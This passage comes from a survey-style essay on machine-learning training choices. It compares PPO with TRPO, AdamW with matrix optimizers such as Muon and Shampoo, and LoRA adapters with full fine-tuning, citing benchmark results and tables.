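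Clipping doesn't strictly keep the probability ratios within the clipping range. At the first gradient step on a batch, every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect, so a large step can move the policy well outside the range. The clipped terms then have zero gradient, so they don't pull the ratios back. Engstrom and colleagues found that the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit. The code-level additions also changed how the KL divergence between successive policies developed over training, so they helped keep PPO stable.

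### Seeds and codebases

Three years earlier, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) had shown how unreliable such comparisons could be. Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if they came from different algorithms. Yet every deep RL paper they reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018).

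They also compared three TRPO programs, using the same settings for each.

| Program | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original code | 1939 | 2674 |
| TRPO, rllab library | 834 | 1303 |
| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines | 205 | 2828 |
| PPO, OpenAI Baselines | 2201 | 2790 |

On HalfCheetah, PPO leads one TRPO implementation by about 2,000 points and another by about 260, and the smaller gap is within the noise of five seeds. Henderson and colleagues identify the Baselines implementation of TRPO as the one used in the PPO paper. It was the weakest on HalfCheetah but the strongest on Hopper, so the choice didn't always favour PPO. Changing only the network's activation function raised the original TRPO code's HalfCheetah score from 1939 to 3041, slightly above PPO's 2971 with the same function. In a wider test with default settings, TRPO's average score was higher than PPO's on three of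 four tasks, though the difference on Walker2d was small.

### Which choices mattered in 250,000 runs

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues at Google built a single program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five robot tasks. They couldn't test every combination, and agents hardly learned when all the settings were chosen at random. So they varied one group of related choices at a time and kept the rest close to PPO's standard settings.

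| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Policy's last layer starts with much smaller weights | 66% higher score on Humanoid |
| Rescaling observations | crucial on every task except Hopper |
| Rescaling the value network's targets | crucial on two tasks, harmful on Walker2d |
| Discount factor γ | large, needs tuning for each task |
| Lowering the learning rate during training | 15% on Ant, very little elsewhere |
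| Normalising advantages in each minibatch | little |
| Clipping the value network's updates | harmful |

The first result was the most surprising, because papers rarely mention how they initialise the policy. Small final weights make the robot's first actions gentle and nearly independent of what it observes. Value clipping was one of the nine additions in the standard PPO program, so users had been copying a detail that made their results worse. The effects don't carry over reliably to other fields. Advantage normalisation made little difference here but fixed PPO's poor performance on programming problems in the Tsinghua study.

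PPO's loss was the best of those tested on four of the five tasks and among the best on the fifth, but the comparison did not include TRPO. The scores also averaged performance over all of training, which favors fast learning. In terms of the first section's curve, the scores show that PPO learns efficiently but give much less information about its ceiling.

### How the algorithm gets the credit

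Andrychowicz and colleagues started from PPO because it was probably the most widely used algorithm of its kind. Their recommendations made PPO easier to use well, although many would also work with other algorithms. Popular methods benefit from this kind of attention, so a later comparison may use a PPO implementation with years of improvements and a TRPO implementation with few. If PPO performs better, its loss function will seem to be the reason, even if those improvements explain the difference.

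The first nine additions, however, came with OpenAI's own program, before PPO had a large community, so careful engineering by the people who released it gave PPO an early lead. A team that downloaded the library in 2017 had good reason to choose PPO, because it was choosing between two programs and PPO's usually scored higher. But it was a mistake to infer from those scores that clipping works better than TRPO's constraint.

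The gains of both methods may also have been misattributed. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, argue that TRPO and PPO beat the basic policy gradient mainly because their programs train the value network more. TRPO programs in four popular libraries update it 5 to 80 times per batch. When the researchers gave the basic method more value updates and changed nothing else, it matched or beat PPO on standard robot tasks. Andrychowicz and colleagues had found the basic loss worse on every task and credited PPO's limit on policy changes. But in their experiments, extra passes over the data updated the policy as well as the value network, and the basic loss performs badly when the policy is updated repeatedly on old data.

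### Did TRPO have the higher ceiling?

Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test of TRPO when it gets as much attention as PPO, in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization*. They were introducing a third algorithm, so they had no obvious reason to favour TRPO or PPO. They compared the two on robot tasks, with and without the code-level additions, and report that TRPO consistently did better in both cases. This is stronger evidence for TRPO than the results of Engstrom and colleagues, in which PPO with the additions still led on Walker2d.

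A recent comparison is more mixed. Mustafaoglu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Optimize Wider, Not Deeper*, ran both methods with eight seeds.

| Task | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2711 | 2583 |
| HalfCheetah | 1604 | 1629 |
| Walker2d | 2518 | 3441 |
| Ant | 2142 | 1029 |
| Humanoid | 739 | 3730 |

TRPO scored five times as high as PPO on Humanoid, while PPO scored twice as high on Ant, a four-legged robot. Both tasks are hard, so difficulty alone can't explain TRPO's advantage on Humanoid.

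Mustafaoglu and colleagues also measured how closely PPO follows the direction that TRPO computes. With four passes over each batch on Hopper, only 22% of the KL divergence in PPO's last update came from movement in that direction. The rest used up the permitted change without contributing to the predicted improvement. The share in TRPO's direction never exceeded 25% at any number of passes, and it was down to 13% with forty. PPO's score peaked at 3210 with ten passes and fell to 1296 with forty, so a developer can't reach a higher score just by using more compute on each batch.

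Their remedy was a version of PPO that trains four copies of the policy on the same batch, each with the data in a different order, and combines them so that some of the unhelpful movement cancels out. It scored 6367 on Humanoid, well above TRPO. TRPO has less to gain from this method because its step doesn't depend on the order of the data. Even so, this was another improvement to PPO on a task where TRPO had been far ahead.

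Nobody seems to have tested whether TRPO has a higher ceiling than PPO, as the first section defines it. Tomar and colleagues came closest by giving both methods the same additions, but a test of ceilings would also need runs long enough to fit a curve to each method. The existing comparisons also use small networks that control simulated robots. For language models, the extra computation in TRPO's second-order step could keep it behind PPO at any realistic compute budget, even if its ceiling is higher.

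## Adam and its harder-to-implement rivals

An optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient of the loss into a change to each weight of a neural network. TRPO had its own complicated rule, while PPO uses a standard optimizer, usually Adam. Most developers also use Adam or its variant AdamW for pretraining, where the choice of optimizer affects far more compute. Adam adjusts each weight separately, whereas Shampoo, from 2018, and Muon, from 2024, treat each matrix of weights as a whole. This can speed up training but is harder to run across many machines.

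### From gradient to update

AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient g and one of g². Each step has three parts:

1. m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g
2. v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²
3. w ← w − η·m / (√v + ε) − η·λ·w

Here η is the learning rate, the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero, and the weight decay λ pulls every weight towards zero. (A small correction makes up for both averages starting at zero.) Dividing by √v means that a weight whose gradients are always 100 times as large as another's moves no further per step, which is one reason Adam works with little tuning.

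Muon works on a whole weight matrix W with a rows and b columns, whose gradient G is a matrix of the same shape. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, give the version that later models adopted:

1. M ← μ·M + G
2. O ← M with all its singular values changed to about 1
3. W ← W − η·( 0.2·√max(a, b)·O + λ·W )

A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts along each of several independent directions. Suppose the first gradient has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Its singular values are 4, along the vector (1, 1), and 2, along (1, −1). Adam's first step replaces each entry with its sign, so both rows become (1, 1). That update doubles the first vector but turns the second into zero. Muon's update has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and acts equally on both vectors. This is meant to keep a few directions from dominating what the matrix learns.

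Computing singular values exactly is slow, so Muon uses an approximation called Newton-Schulz iteration. It scales M down to X and then repeats

X ← 3.4445·X − 4.7750·(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315·(XXᵀ)²X

five times. Singular values of 0.9 and 0.1 come out as 0.68 and 0.71, which is close enough. Liu and colleagues found that ten repetitions gave a more accurate result but no better model.

Shampoo also keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, which record how the rows and columns of the gradient vary together, and uses them to rescale the update. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that Shampoo's update becomes the same as Muon's if all the averaging is switched off. SOAP, a newer relative, uses Shampoo's averages to choose a new set of coordinates and then runs Adam in them.

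### Memory and communication

AdamW stores two extra numbers per weight and Muon stores one. At 4 bytes per number, AdamW's averages take 80 gigabytes for a model with 10 billion weights, and Muon's take about 40. The real saving is slightly smaller because developers still use AdamW for the embeddings, the output layer and a few other weights. Shampoo can need far more memory than either. For a 4,096 by 21,504 matrix, which has 88 million weights, the average of GᵀG alone has 462 million entries unless the program splits the matrix into blocks.

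Muon is harder to implement than AdamW because GPUs must exchange more data. Large training runs divide the optimizer's data among many GPUs. With AdamW any division works, since no weight's update depends on another's, but Muon needs the whole matrix on one GPU to compute an update. In Moonshot's version, each GPU collects the missing pieces, computes the full update and discards the part it doesn't need. AdamW sends 8 bytes per weight at each step, 4 to combine the gradients and 4 to share the new weights. Muon adds at most 2 more, which makes its traffic at most 1.25 times AdamW's, and Liu and colleagues noticed no slowdown.

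A model with larger matrices might fare worse, because doubling both sides of a matrix multiplies the number of weights by four but the work of Newton-Schulz by eight. *Dion* (2025) estimated Muon's overhead for Llama 3 405B, which has very large matrices, and concluded that the orthogonalisation (step 2) would be a bottleneck even with perfect communication, because many GPUs would repeat the same calculation.

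### Adam's long lead

For years there was little reason to implement an optimizer harder than Adam. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) listed more than a hundred optimizers and tested the 15 most popular on eight problems, including image classification and predicting the next character of *War and Peace*. The tests covered every combination of four tuning budgets and four learning-rate schedules, and required training 53,760 networks. No optimizer clearly won, and none of the newer ones consistently beat Adam. Trying several optimizers at their default settings worked about as well as tuning one of them.

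These results support Adam as a sensible default, but they don't rule out a better method. Schmidt and colleagues mostly left out methods like Shampoo, and their longest problem took five and a half hours on one old GPU. They argued that there were "now enough optimizers" and that researchers should look for structurally new ones.

### Shampoo's win at AlgoPerf

AlgoPerf, a competition with 18 entries from ten teams, tested such methods more thoroughly. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Each entry had to train networks to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight tasks, such as translation, speech recognition and medical imaging. The organisers measured actual time, so needing fewer steps helped an optimizer only if it reduced the total time.

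In one track, entrants supplied a range of settings and the organisers counted the best of five tries. Distributed Shampoo won, running about 28% faster on average than the baseline, a tuned variant of AdamW. It was the fastest on only two of the eight tasks and took more than twice as long as the fastest entry on translation, but it was reliable across most tasks. The other track allowed no outside tuning. Schedule-Free AdamW won that track and was the only entry to beat its baseline, by about 8%.

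Variants of Adam have kept their lead where no tuning is allowed. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) evaluated 13 new entries in October, after the benchmark had gained a language-modelling task. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first, and an entry that was effectively plain AdamW came second. Shampoo won the original competition without having to spread its matrices over a large cluster, because the competition ran on single machines with eight GPUs.

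### Moonshot's claim of half the compute

Muon came from people competing to train small language models quickly. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, used it to match the smallest GPT-2 1.35 times faster than the previous record. The Chinese company Moonshot AI then tried it on larger models and found that the gains faded because some weights kept growing. Moonshot fixed this by adding weight decay. It also multiplied Muon's steps by 0.2·√max(a, b), where a and b are the dimensions of the weight matrix. This makes the steps about as large as AdamW's, so a developer can reuse the learning rate and weight decay already tuned for AdamW.

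Liu and colleagues trained five models of 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters with each optimizer and fitted a curve to the final losses. Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss. The fitted curves also suggest that this advantage shrinks. Loss falls with compute to the power −0.054 for AdamW and −0.052 for Muon, so AdamW slowly catches up. With 1,000 times the compute, Muon would need roughly 68% of what AdamW needs. (The exponents are rounded, so the true figure could be several points higher or lower.)

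They also trained a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with each optimizer on 1.2 trillion tokens. Muon raised the programming score on HumanEval from 29.3 to 37.2 and the MATH score from 16.1 to 19.8. General-knowledge scores hardly changed, and one reasoning benchmark score fell by two points.

In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that training on 15.5 trillion tokens produced no loss spikes. Preventing them required one more addition, which keeps the model's attention scores from growing too large. The smooth run was probably as persuasive to other laboratories as the estimated savings, since a failed pretraining run at this scale would waste far more than a faster optimizer could save.

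### Equal tuning and a smaller gain

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many of the speed-ups reported for new optimizers came from unequal tuning, which had already produced false gains among GANs. They changed only the learning rate in a popular AdamW recipe from GPT-3 and made a 100-million-parameter model train twice as fast. Researchers had claimed a twofold gain over the same recipe for several new optimizers.

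The team then tuned AdamW and ten rivals with the same procedure. Starting from published settings, they varied one setting at a time, kept any value that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. They did this for several model sizes and amounts of data, and fitted formulas to predict good settings for models of 1.2 billion parameters. They measured a rival's speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW would need to match its final loss, divided by the number the rival used.

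The optimizers that treat each matrix as a whole were the fastest, but no speed-up exceeded 1.4×. For Muon and SOAP, the speed-up fell from about 1.3× or 1.4× at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1× at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, lower loss no longer led to better benchmark scores, with AdamW averaging 67.2% and Muon 67.0%. Curves fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would end slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues measured speed-up in tokens rather than time, so steps that take 10% longer would cancel a speed-up of 1.1×.

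They also found that as models and datasets grow, a developer has to retune four of AdamW's settings (learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size) but only the learning rate for Muon. Muon is easier to tune in this respect, though it is harder to program for a cluster.

### Why the estimates differ

*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) came out between Moonshot's estimate and the one by Wen and colleagues, and found that Muon needs 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW at 0.1 to 4 billion parameters. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) recovered part of the lost gain in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* with a method called Hyperball. Instead of using weight decay, Hyperball holds the overall size of each weight matrix fixed, so the optimizer changes only the matrix's direction.

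| Study | Parameters | Speed-up over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.4–1.5B | 1.9 |
| *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* | 0.1–4B | 1.1–1.2 |
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | 0.1B | 1.3–1.4 |
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | 1.2B | 1.1 |
| Wen and colleagues, 2026, with Hyperball | 1.2B | 1.2–1.3 |

(The first row compares compute and the others compare tokens.)

Moonshot's figure is the outlier, possibly because of how AdamW was tuned. Liu and colleagues searched for good AdamW settings and reused them for Muon, which should have favored AdamW. But for their model with 545 million parameters they chose a learning rate of about 0.0009, while Wen and colleagues generally found the best rates between 0.004 and 0.008 at nearly the same size. The two teams used different data and batch sizes, so this suggests but doesn't prove that Moonshot's baseline was weak. The large gains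 on programming problems are uncertain for a different reason. Moonshot compared the two models partway through a planned run, before the learning rate had come down, and Wen and colleagues showed that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse during that last phase.

Batch size also affects how these optimizers compare. Khona and colleagues, at Nvidia, trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on batches of at least 25 million tokens, whereas Wen and colleagues' best AdamW runs on small models used about half a million. Muon had a lower loss than AdamW at 25 million tokens per batch, and Muon and SOAP stayed stable up to 100 million, where AdamW got worse. Larger batches let more GPUs work on each step, so a laboratory with a huge cluster can finish sooner even if it saves few tokens. The larger batches may be why Muon still helped at model sizes where, based on the 2025 curves, it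 should have fallen behind.

Nvidia's benchmark scores were less clear than the losses. On a 30-billion-parameter model with equal batches, Muon raised the mathematics average from 79.7 to 82.5 and left coding at 62.2. On the 72-billion-parameter model, where Muon used batches twice as large, coding rose from 59.0 to 63.5 but mathematics fell from 84.0 to 80.8. Khona and colleagues matched the optimizers' step sizes instead of tuning each optimizer separately. This saves compute but, on the 2025 evidence, does not guarantee a fair comparison.

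SOAP slightly outperformed Muon in these tests, but only after the team changed its implementation. The original program updates SOAP's coordinates every ten steps to save time. With large batches, this made a small model's loss oscillate, and an 8-billion-parameter run diverged. The team had to update the coordinates at every step, using the newest gradient, which adds computation to an already computationally demanding method.

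### How Muon became practical

By 2026 several leading open models used Muon. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) cites faster convergence and better stability as the reasons for using it on most of the model, with AdamW for the embeddings, output layer and normalisation weights. The developers rescaled Muon's steps so that they could keep their AdamW settings, as Moonshot had suggested. *Gram Newton-Schulz* lists Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5 as further examples. Small teams have tried Muon too. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a family of Portuguese models, reports a pilot with 0.6 billion parameters and 25 billion tokens. In that pilot, Muon combined with AdamW gave a more stable run and a better final score than AdamW alone.

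*Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's early success with Muon partly to luck. The training libraries of the time stored weights in long continuous buffers, which kept most matrices in one piece. Kimi K2 also consists mainly of many small expert matrices, and the way Moonshot divided the model among its GPUs spread Muon's work evenly. Newer versions of the libraries stopped storing weights this way. Most distributed training software was developed around Adam and splits matrices at arbitrary points. This is a form of lock-in that no single model developer had much reason to undo.

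Companies that supply hardware and software did have a reason to do this engineering work. Nvidia's Megatron-LM library now includes an optimizer that assigns whole matrices to each GPU and sends the updated weights while the next step is running. *DMuon* (2026) describes another system, with step times that are on average within 2% of AdamW's. *Gram Newton-Schulz* speeds up the orthogonalisation itself. Ordinary users can now find Muon as a built-in optimizer in Keras and PyTorch. *Muown* (2026) uses the PyTorch version in most of its experiments.

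Shared software matters because the saving from a faster optimizer grows with the size of the run, while the engineering effort to implement it is largely fixed. A 1.1x speed-up saves 9% of the tokens. That would be worth $4.5 million on a $50 million run, enough to pay several engineers, but only $450 on a $5,000 run. A small team therefore had good reason to stay with AdamW until shared software let it switch by changing a line of code.

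### Speed or a different ceiling

The studies of DPO and PPO compared how good a model each method can produce. Most optimizer studies measure how soon training reaches a given loss, which relates to C_mid from the first section. A faster optimizer gives a better model on a fixed budget, but a slower one could reach the same loss later.

Finding a difference in ceilings would require fixing the model's size, adding more and more data, and checking whether the losses level off at different floors. Moonshot's curves can't show this because they are plain power laws, which fall towards zero. The 2025 study by Wen and colleagues found that, at a fixed model size, the speed-ups of SOAP, Muon and a third matrix method over AdamW grew with the amount of data, which hints at a difference in ceilings. If these methods had a lower floor, AdamW would need more and more data to match them, until no amount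 was enough. But the speed-ups could also grow if the methods approached the same floor more steeply.

In the Hyperball study, Wen and colleagues did fit loss floors, after training a 130-million-parameter model on budgets from 1 billion to 128 billion tokens and tuning the learning rate each time. The fitted floor was 3.065 for Muon with Hyperball and 3.079 for Muon with weight decay. If the fit is right, Muon with weight decay could never bring this model to a loss of 3.07. However, both methods were forms of Muon, so the result is about how to control the size of the weights. In a separate test with 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball ended with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, but the test used one run of each, with settings chosen by hand.

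A lower pretraining loss may also fail to carry over to post-training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their two 16-billion-parameter models with both optimizers. On GSM8K, the model that used Muon throughout scored 68.0% and the one that used AdamW throughout scored 64.6%. Switching from AdamW to Muon for fine-tuning gave 62.1%. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B, a public model, gave 89.8% with Adam and 85.8% with Muon. These results are a reason to fine-tune AdamW-pretrained models with AdamW, whichever optimizer is better for pretraining. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), a November study of models with 30 to 600 million parameters, reports that which optimizer does better after fine-tuning depends on how long pretraining lasted.

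## Low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning, whether with Adam or Muon, trains every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which a Microsoft team introduced in 2021, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. It works with SFT, DPO or RL and needs far less memory than full fine-tuning. LoRA can make only some of the changes that full fine-tuning can make, so in principle it can't have the higher ceiling on the training objective. How often this limit matters is an open question.

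### Two thin matrices

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, each of which turns a list of input numbers into a list of outputs. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that fine-tuning needs to change these matrices in only a few directions. They replaced each matrix W that they wanted to adapt with

W + (α/r) · B · A

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, and the constant α scales the addition. Training changes only A and B, which together form the adapter. B starts at zero, so the adapter does not change the model's output at the start of training.

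Suppose W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16. A condenses the 4,096 inputs into 16 numbers, and B expands those into 4,096 corrections to the output. A and B have 65,536 entries each, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. At rank 256 it trains 2.1 million, or 12.5%. After training, a developer can add the product BA to W, and the model then runs as fast as the original.

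LoRA's main saving is in memory. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) counts 16 bytes per weight for full fine-tuning with Adam, 12 of them for the gradient and Adam's two averages. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte data-centre GPU can hold. LoRA needs gradients and averages only for the adapter, and can store the frozen weights in 2 bytes each. With an adapter 1% the size of the model, the total is about 15 gigabytes. Both totals exclude intermediate results, which grow with the batch size and the length of the text. The saving matters less to a team with more hardware, since eight GPUs can share the 112 gigabytes at 14 each.

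LoRA saves less computation than memory. For each matrix, full fine-tuning computes the output, passes the gradient back to the input, and computes the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA skips the third step, so it needs slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning. The saving is smaller in RL because the policy must still generate its answers. The total falls from 4 units per token to about 3, by the rough count used for GRPO with program-checked rewards. Less arithmetic may not shorten a run. Biderman and colleagues found that standard LoRA implementations tended to train more slowly than full fine-tuning at the same batch size.

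### How LoRA became a default

Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA matched or outperformed full fine-tuning. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the 125-million-parameter RoBERTa model averaged 87.2 with LoRA and 86.4 with full fine-tuning, although the full fine-tuning score came from earlier work. On GPT-3, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file saved for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

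LoRA was the only option for some projects, such as *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026), a small RL project that couldn't train all the parameters on its 48-gigabyte GPU. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) attributes LoRA's wide use to its "efficiency and ease of implementation". Li's comparison of DPO variants also used adapters for its 7-billion-parameter runs.

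Well-funded developers were slower to adopt LoRA. *Tina* (2025), which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with LoRA and RL, noted that most open reasoning models of the time relied on full fine-tuning. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) describes a similar division, with leading laboratories training every weight and academics using LoRA. This division resembles the earlier split between PPO in commercial products and DPO in academic work.

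### Code and mathematics on Llama 2

GLUE is easy for models with billions of parameters, so Biderman and colleagues tested LoRA on harder material. They trained Llama 2 7B on code and on mathematics. For each subject, they used either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, as in pretraining, or a set of questions with answers (73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics). They tried ranks 16, 64 and 256 and searched for the best learning rate for each method.

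| Training data | Test | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | HumanEval | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematics, raw text | GSM8K | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Code, questions and answers | HumanEval | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | GSM8K | 63.4% | 64.2% |

(Each figure is the method's best score over the different lengths of training.)

On raw text, the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning widened as the amount of data grew. Full fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens of code did about as well as LoRA on 20 billion. On questions and answers, LoRA could match full fine-tuning at rank 256, but the ranks most people used sometimes fell short. After four passes over the code questions, rank 16 scored 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7%. For mathematics, rank 64 came within two points of full fine-tuning. On Tülu 2's general mix of chat and other tasks, even low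 ranks matched full fine-tuning.

LoRA better preserved the model's existing knowledge. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the average score on three tests of common sense and school science was 61.7% with LoRA and 54.5% with full fine-tuning. After training on mathematics, the two methods hardly differed. LoRA causes less forgetting partly because it changes the model less. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found less forgetting with LoRA even when both methods had fitted the new task equally well, except at high learning rates.

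Biderman and colleagues also examined the weight changes from full fine-tuning on the raw code. Capturing 90% of the variation in these changes took 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical adapter has. This may explain LoRA's shortfall, although there could still be a good low-rank solution that full fine-tuning didn't find.

### The conditions for equal results

*LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman et al., Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes when LoRA can match full fine-tuning. Its experiments covered ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with the learning rate tuned separately for each condition.

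In SFT on two public datasets, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curves. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, and the smallest ones fell behind soonest. According to Thinking Machines Lab, to match full fine-tuning, the adapter must have enough capacity for the information in the data, and developers must apply LoRA to all the layers, especially the feed-forward ones, which contain most of the weights. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention layers. In the lab's tests, adapters on attention alone did worse than adapters of the same total size on the feed-forward layers.

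LoRA also needs its own settings. Its best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so a team that reuses its full fine-tuning rate will probably underestimate LoRA. Very large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning in some tests, and raising the rank didn't help. Researchers still disagree on how to set the scaling constant α. Biderman and colleagues found it crucial to raise α along with the rank, while Thinking Machines Lab kept it at 32 and found no better setting.

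When the data exceeded the adapter's capacity, training became less efficient, but the loss didn't stop at a distinct floor. In the terms of the first section, this looks more like a larger C_mid than a lower A, though either one gives a team with a fixed budget a worse model.

In RL on GSM8K or MATH, even a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. The results were similar for Qwen3 8B on DeepMath, a larger and harder set of problems. Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret*, named after the original study, explains how to reproduce the experiments with the company's TRL library.

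### At most one bit per answer

Thinking Machines Lab had expected the RL result because of an argument about information. In SFT, someone else has written the example, and every token gives the model new information, about 1 bit per token at typical losses. In RL, the policy writes the answers, so only the reward contains new information about the task. However long the answer is, a pass-or-fail reward gives 1 bit if the policy succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits if it succeeds one time in ten, and 0.08 bits if it succeeds one time in a hundred.

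In the MATH runs, the policy wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems. At one bit per answer, it could learn at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters, and earlier research suggests that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits. The 5.3 million answers in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run likewise gave at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that LoRA could reproduce that run, but has not reported trying it. If each attempt gave one bit, a rank-32 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model could hold the information from even 100 million attempts, roughly the scale of Beam's RL run in 2026.

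The count also fits LoRA's failure on raw text. Twenty billion tokens contain up to about 20 billion bits, while a rank-256 adapter for Llama 2 7B has some 640 million parameters and could store about 1.3 billion bits. The count fits the results on code questions less well. A rank-16 adapter could store about 80 million bits, slightly more than the 73 million in the data, yet it scored 14 points below full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that it can't yet make accurate forecasts this way.

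Storage isn't the only possible constraint. A model needs very few bits to learn that the reward favours answers in French. If it already knows French, a small change to its weights is enough to act on this, but otherwise it needs a much larger one. The argument also assumes a single reward per answer. On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token, so a small adapter might run out of capacity sooner. In *SRPO* (2026), a method with a distillation stage, a rank-128 adapter still reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on AIME 2024.

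### RL tests since then

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) took the argument to an extreme. It fixed the directions in which each matrix could change and trained only a handful of numbers, shared across layers, that control how those directions are mixed. With 13 trained numbers, RL raised Qwen2.5 7B Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, while SFT reached only 83%. Some of this gain may come from learning the expected answer format, because the same model scored 88% before training in the paper's other set-up.

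Three more studies compared adapters with full fine-tuning in RL. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, trained a small model that had already been taught to reason using R1's outputs. Kazakov and Javat started from a pretrained model without SFT. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared several rewards based on language models grading answers against rubrics (lists of criteria).

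| Model or reward | Task | Adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | six mathematics benchmarks | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Math | six mathematics benchmarks | 55.0 | 59.5 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | six mathematics benchmarks | 42.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | hard DeepMath problems | 78.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | logic puzzles | 11.8 | 19.1 |
| Weakest rubric reward | rubric-graded answers | 29.5 | 29.6 |
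| Best rubric reward | rubric-graded answers | 29.5 | 33.0 |

(The first two rows are from Morris and colleagues, with about 100,000 trained numbers. They took the full fine-tuning scores from another paper.)

Adapters matched full fine-tuning in three of the seven comparisons and fell behind in the other four, but unequal tuning could account for some of the gaps. Yin and colleagues used one learning rate for every method in their main comparison, although the best rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning usually differ by a factor of ten. Their rank-1 adapter ended with exactly the starting model's average of 40.5, possibly because it had too little capacity or because the learning rate was too low. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) found that LoRA gained 1.9 points on classifying unsafe prompts when it got its own learning rate, and the two methods became statistically equivalent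 over 15 seeds each.

Kazakov and Javat also found that accuracy on the DeepMath problems fell from 79.3% at rank 1 to 73.1% at rank 64, then collapsed to 4.7% at rank 128. A rank-128 adapter can represent every change that a rank-1 adapter can, so the collapse must come from training, not from a lack of capacity. They used the same learning rate for all ranks, and note that Thinking Machines Lab saw no such collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. The gap on puzzles comes from a single seed. QuanTA, an adapter with a different structure, scored 20.6% on the puzzles while training less than 0.6% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, so the number of trained parameters alone can't explain LoRA's low score.

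These runs were also short. Kazakov and Javat made 674 updates, and Yin and colleagues made 1,024 on the small model, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Khatri and colleagues showed that settings that perform better early in RL can end up worse, so short runs are weak evidence that an adapter would keep up with full fine-tuning in a long one. Yin and colleagues list longer training as future work.

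As with DPO, researchers have proposed many variants of LoRA, and much of their advantage disappears with tuning. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found that one variant led plain LoRA by 11 points on GSM8K at a very low learning rate, but plain LoRA's best score across the full range of rates was higher than that of most variants. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found almost no difference between methods once each had a suitable learning rate. DoRA, which trains the size and direction of the changes separately, beat full fine-tuning by nearly seven points in Kazakov and Javat's first DeepMath run. Over three seeds, its lead was about one point, far less than the variation between runs.

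### When the limit matters

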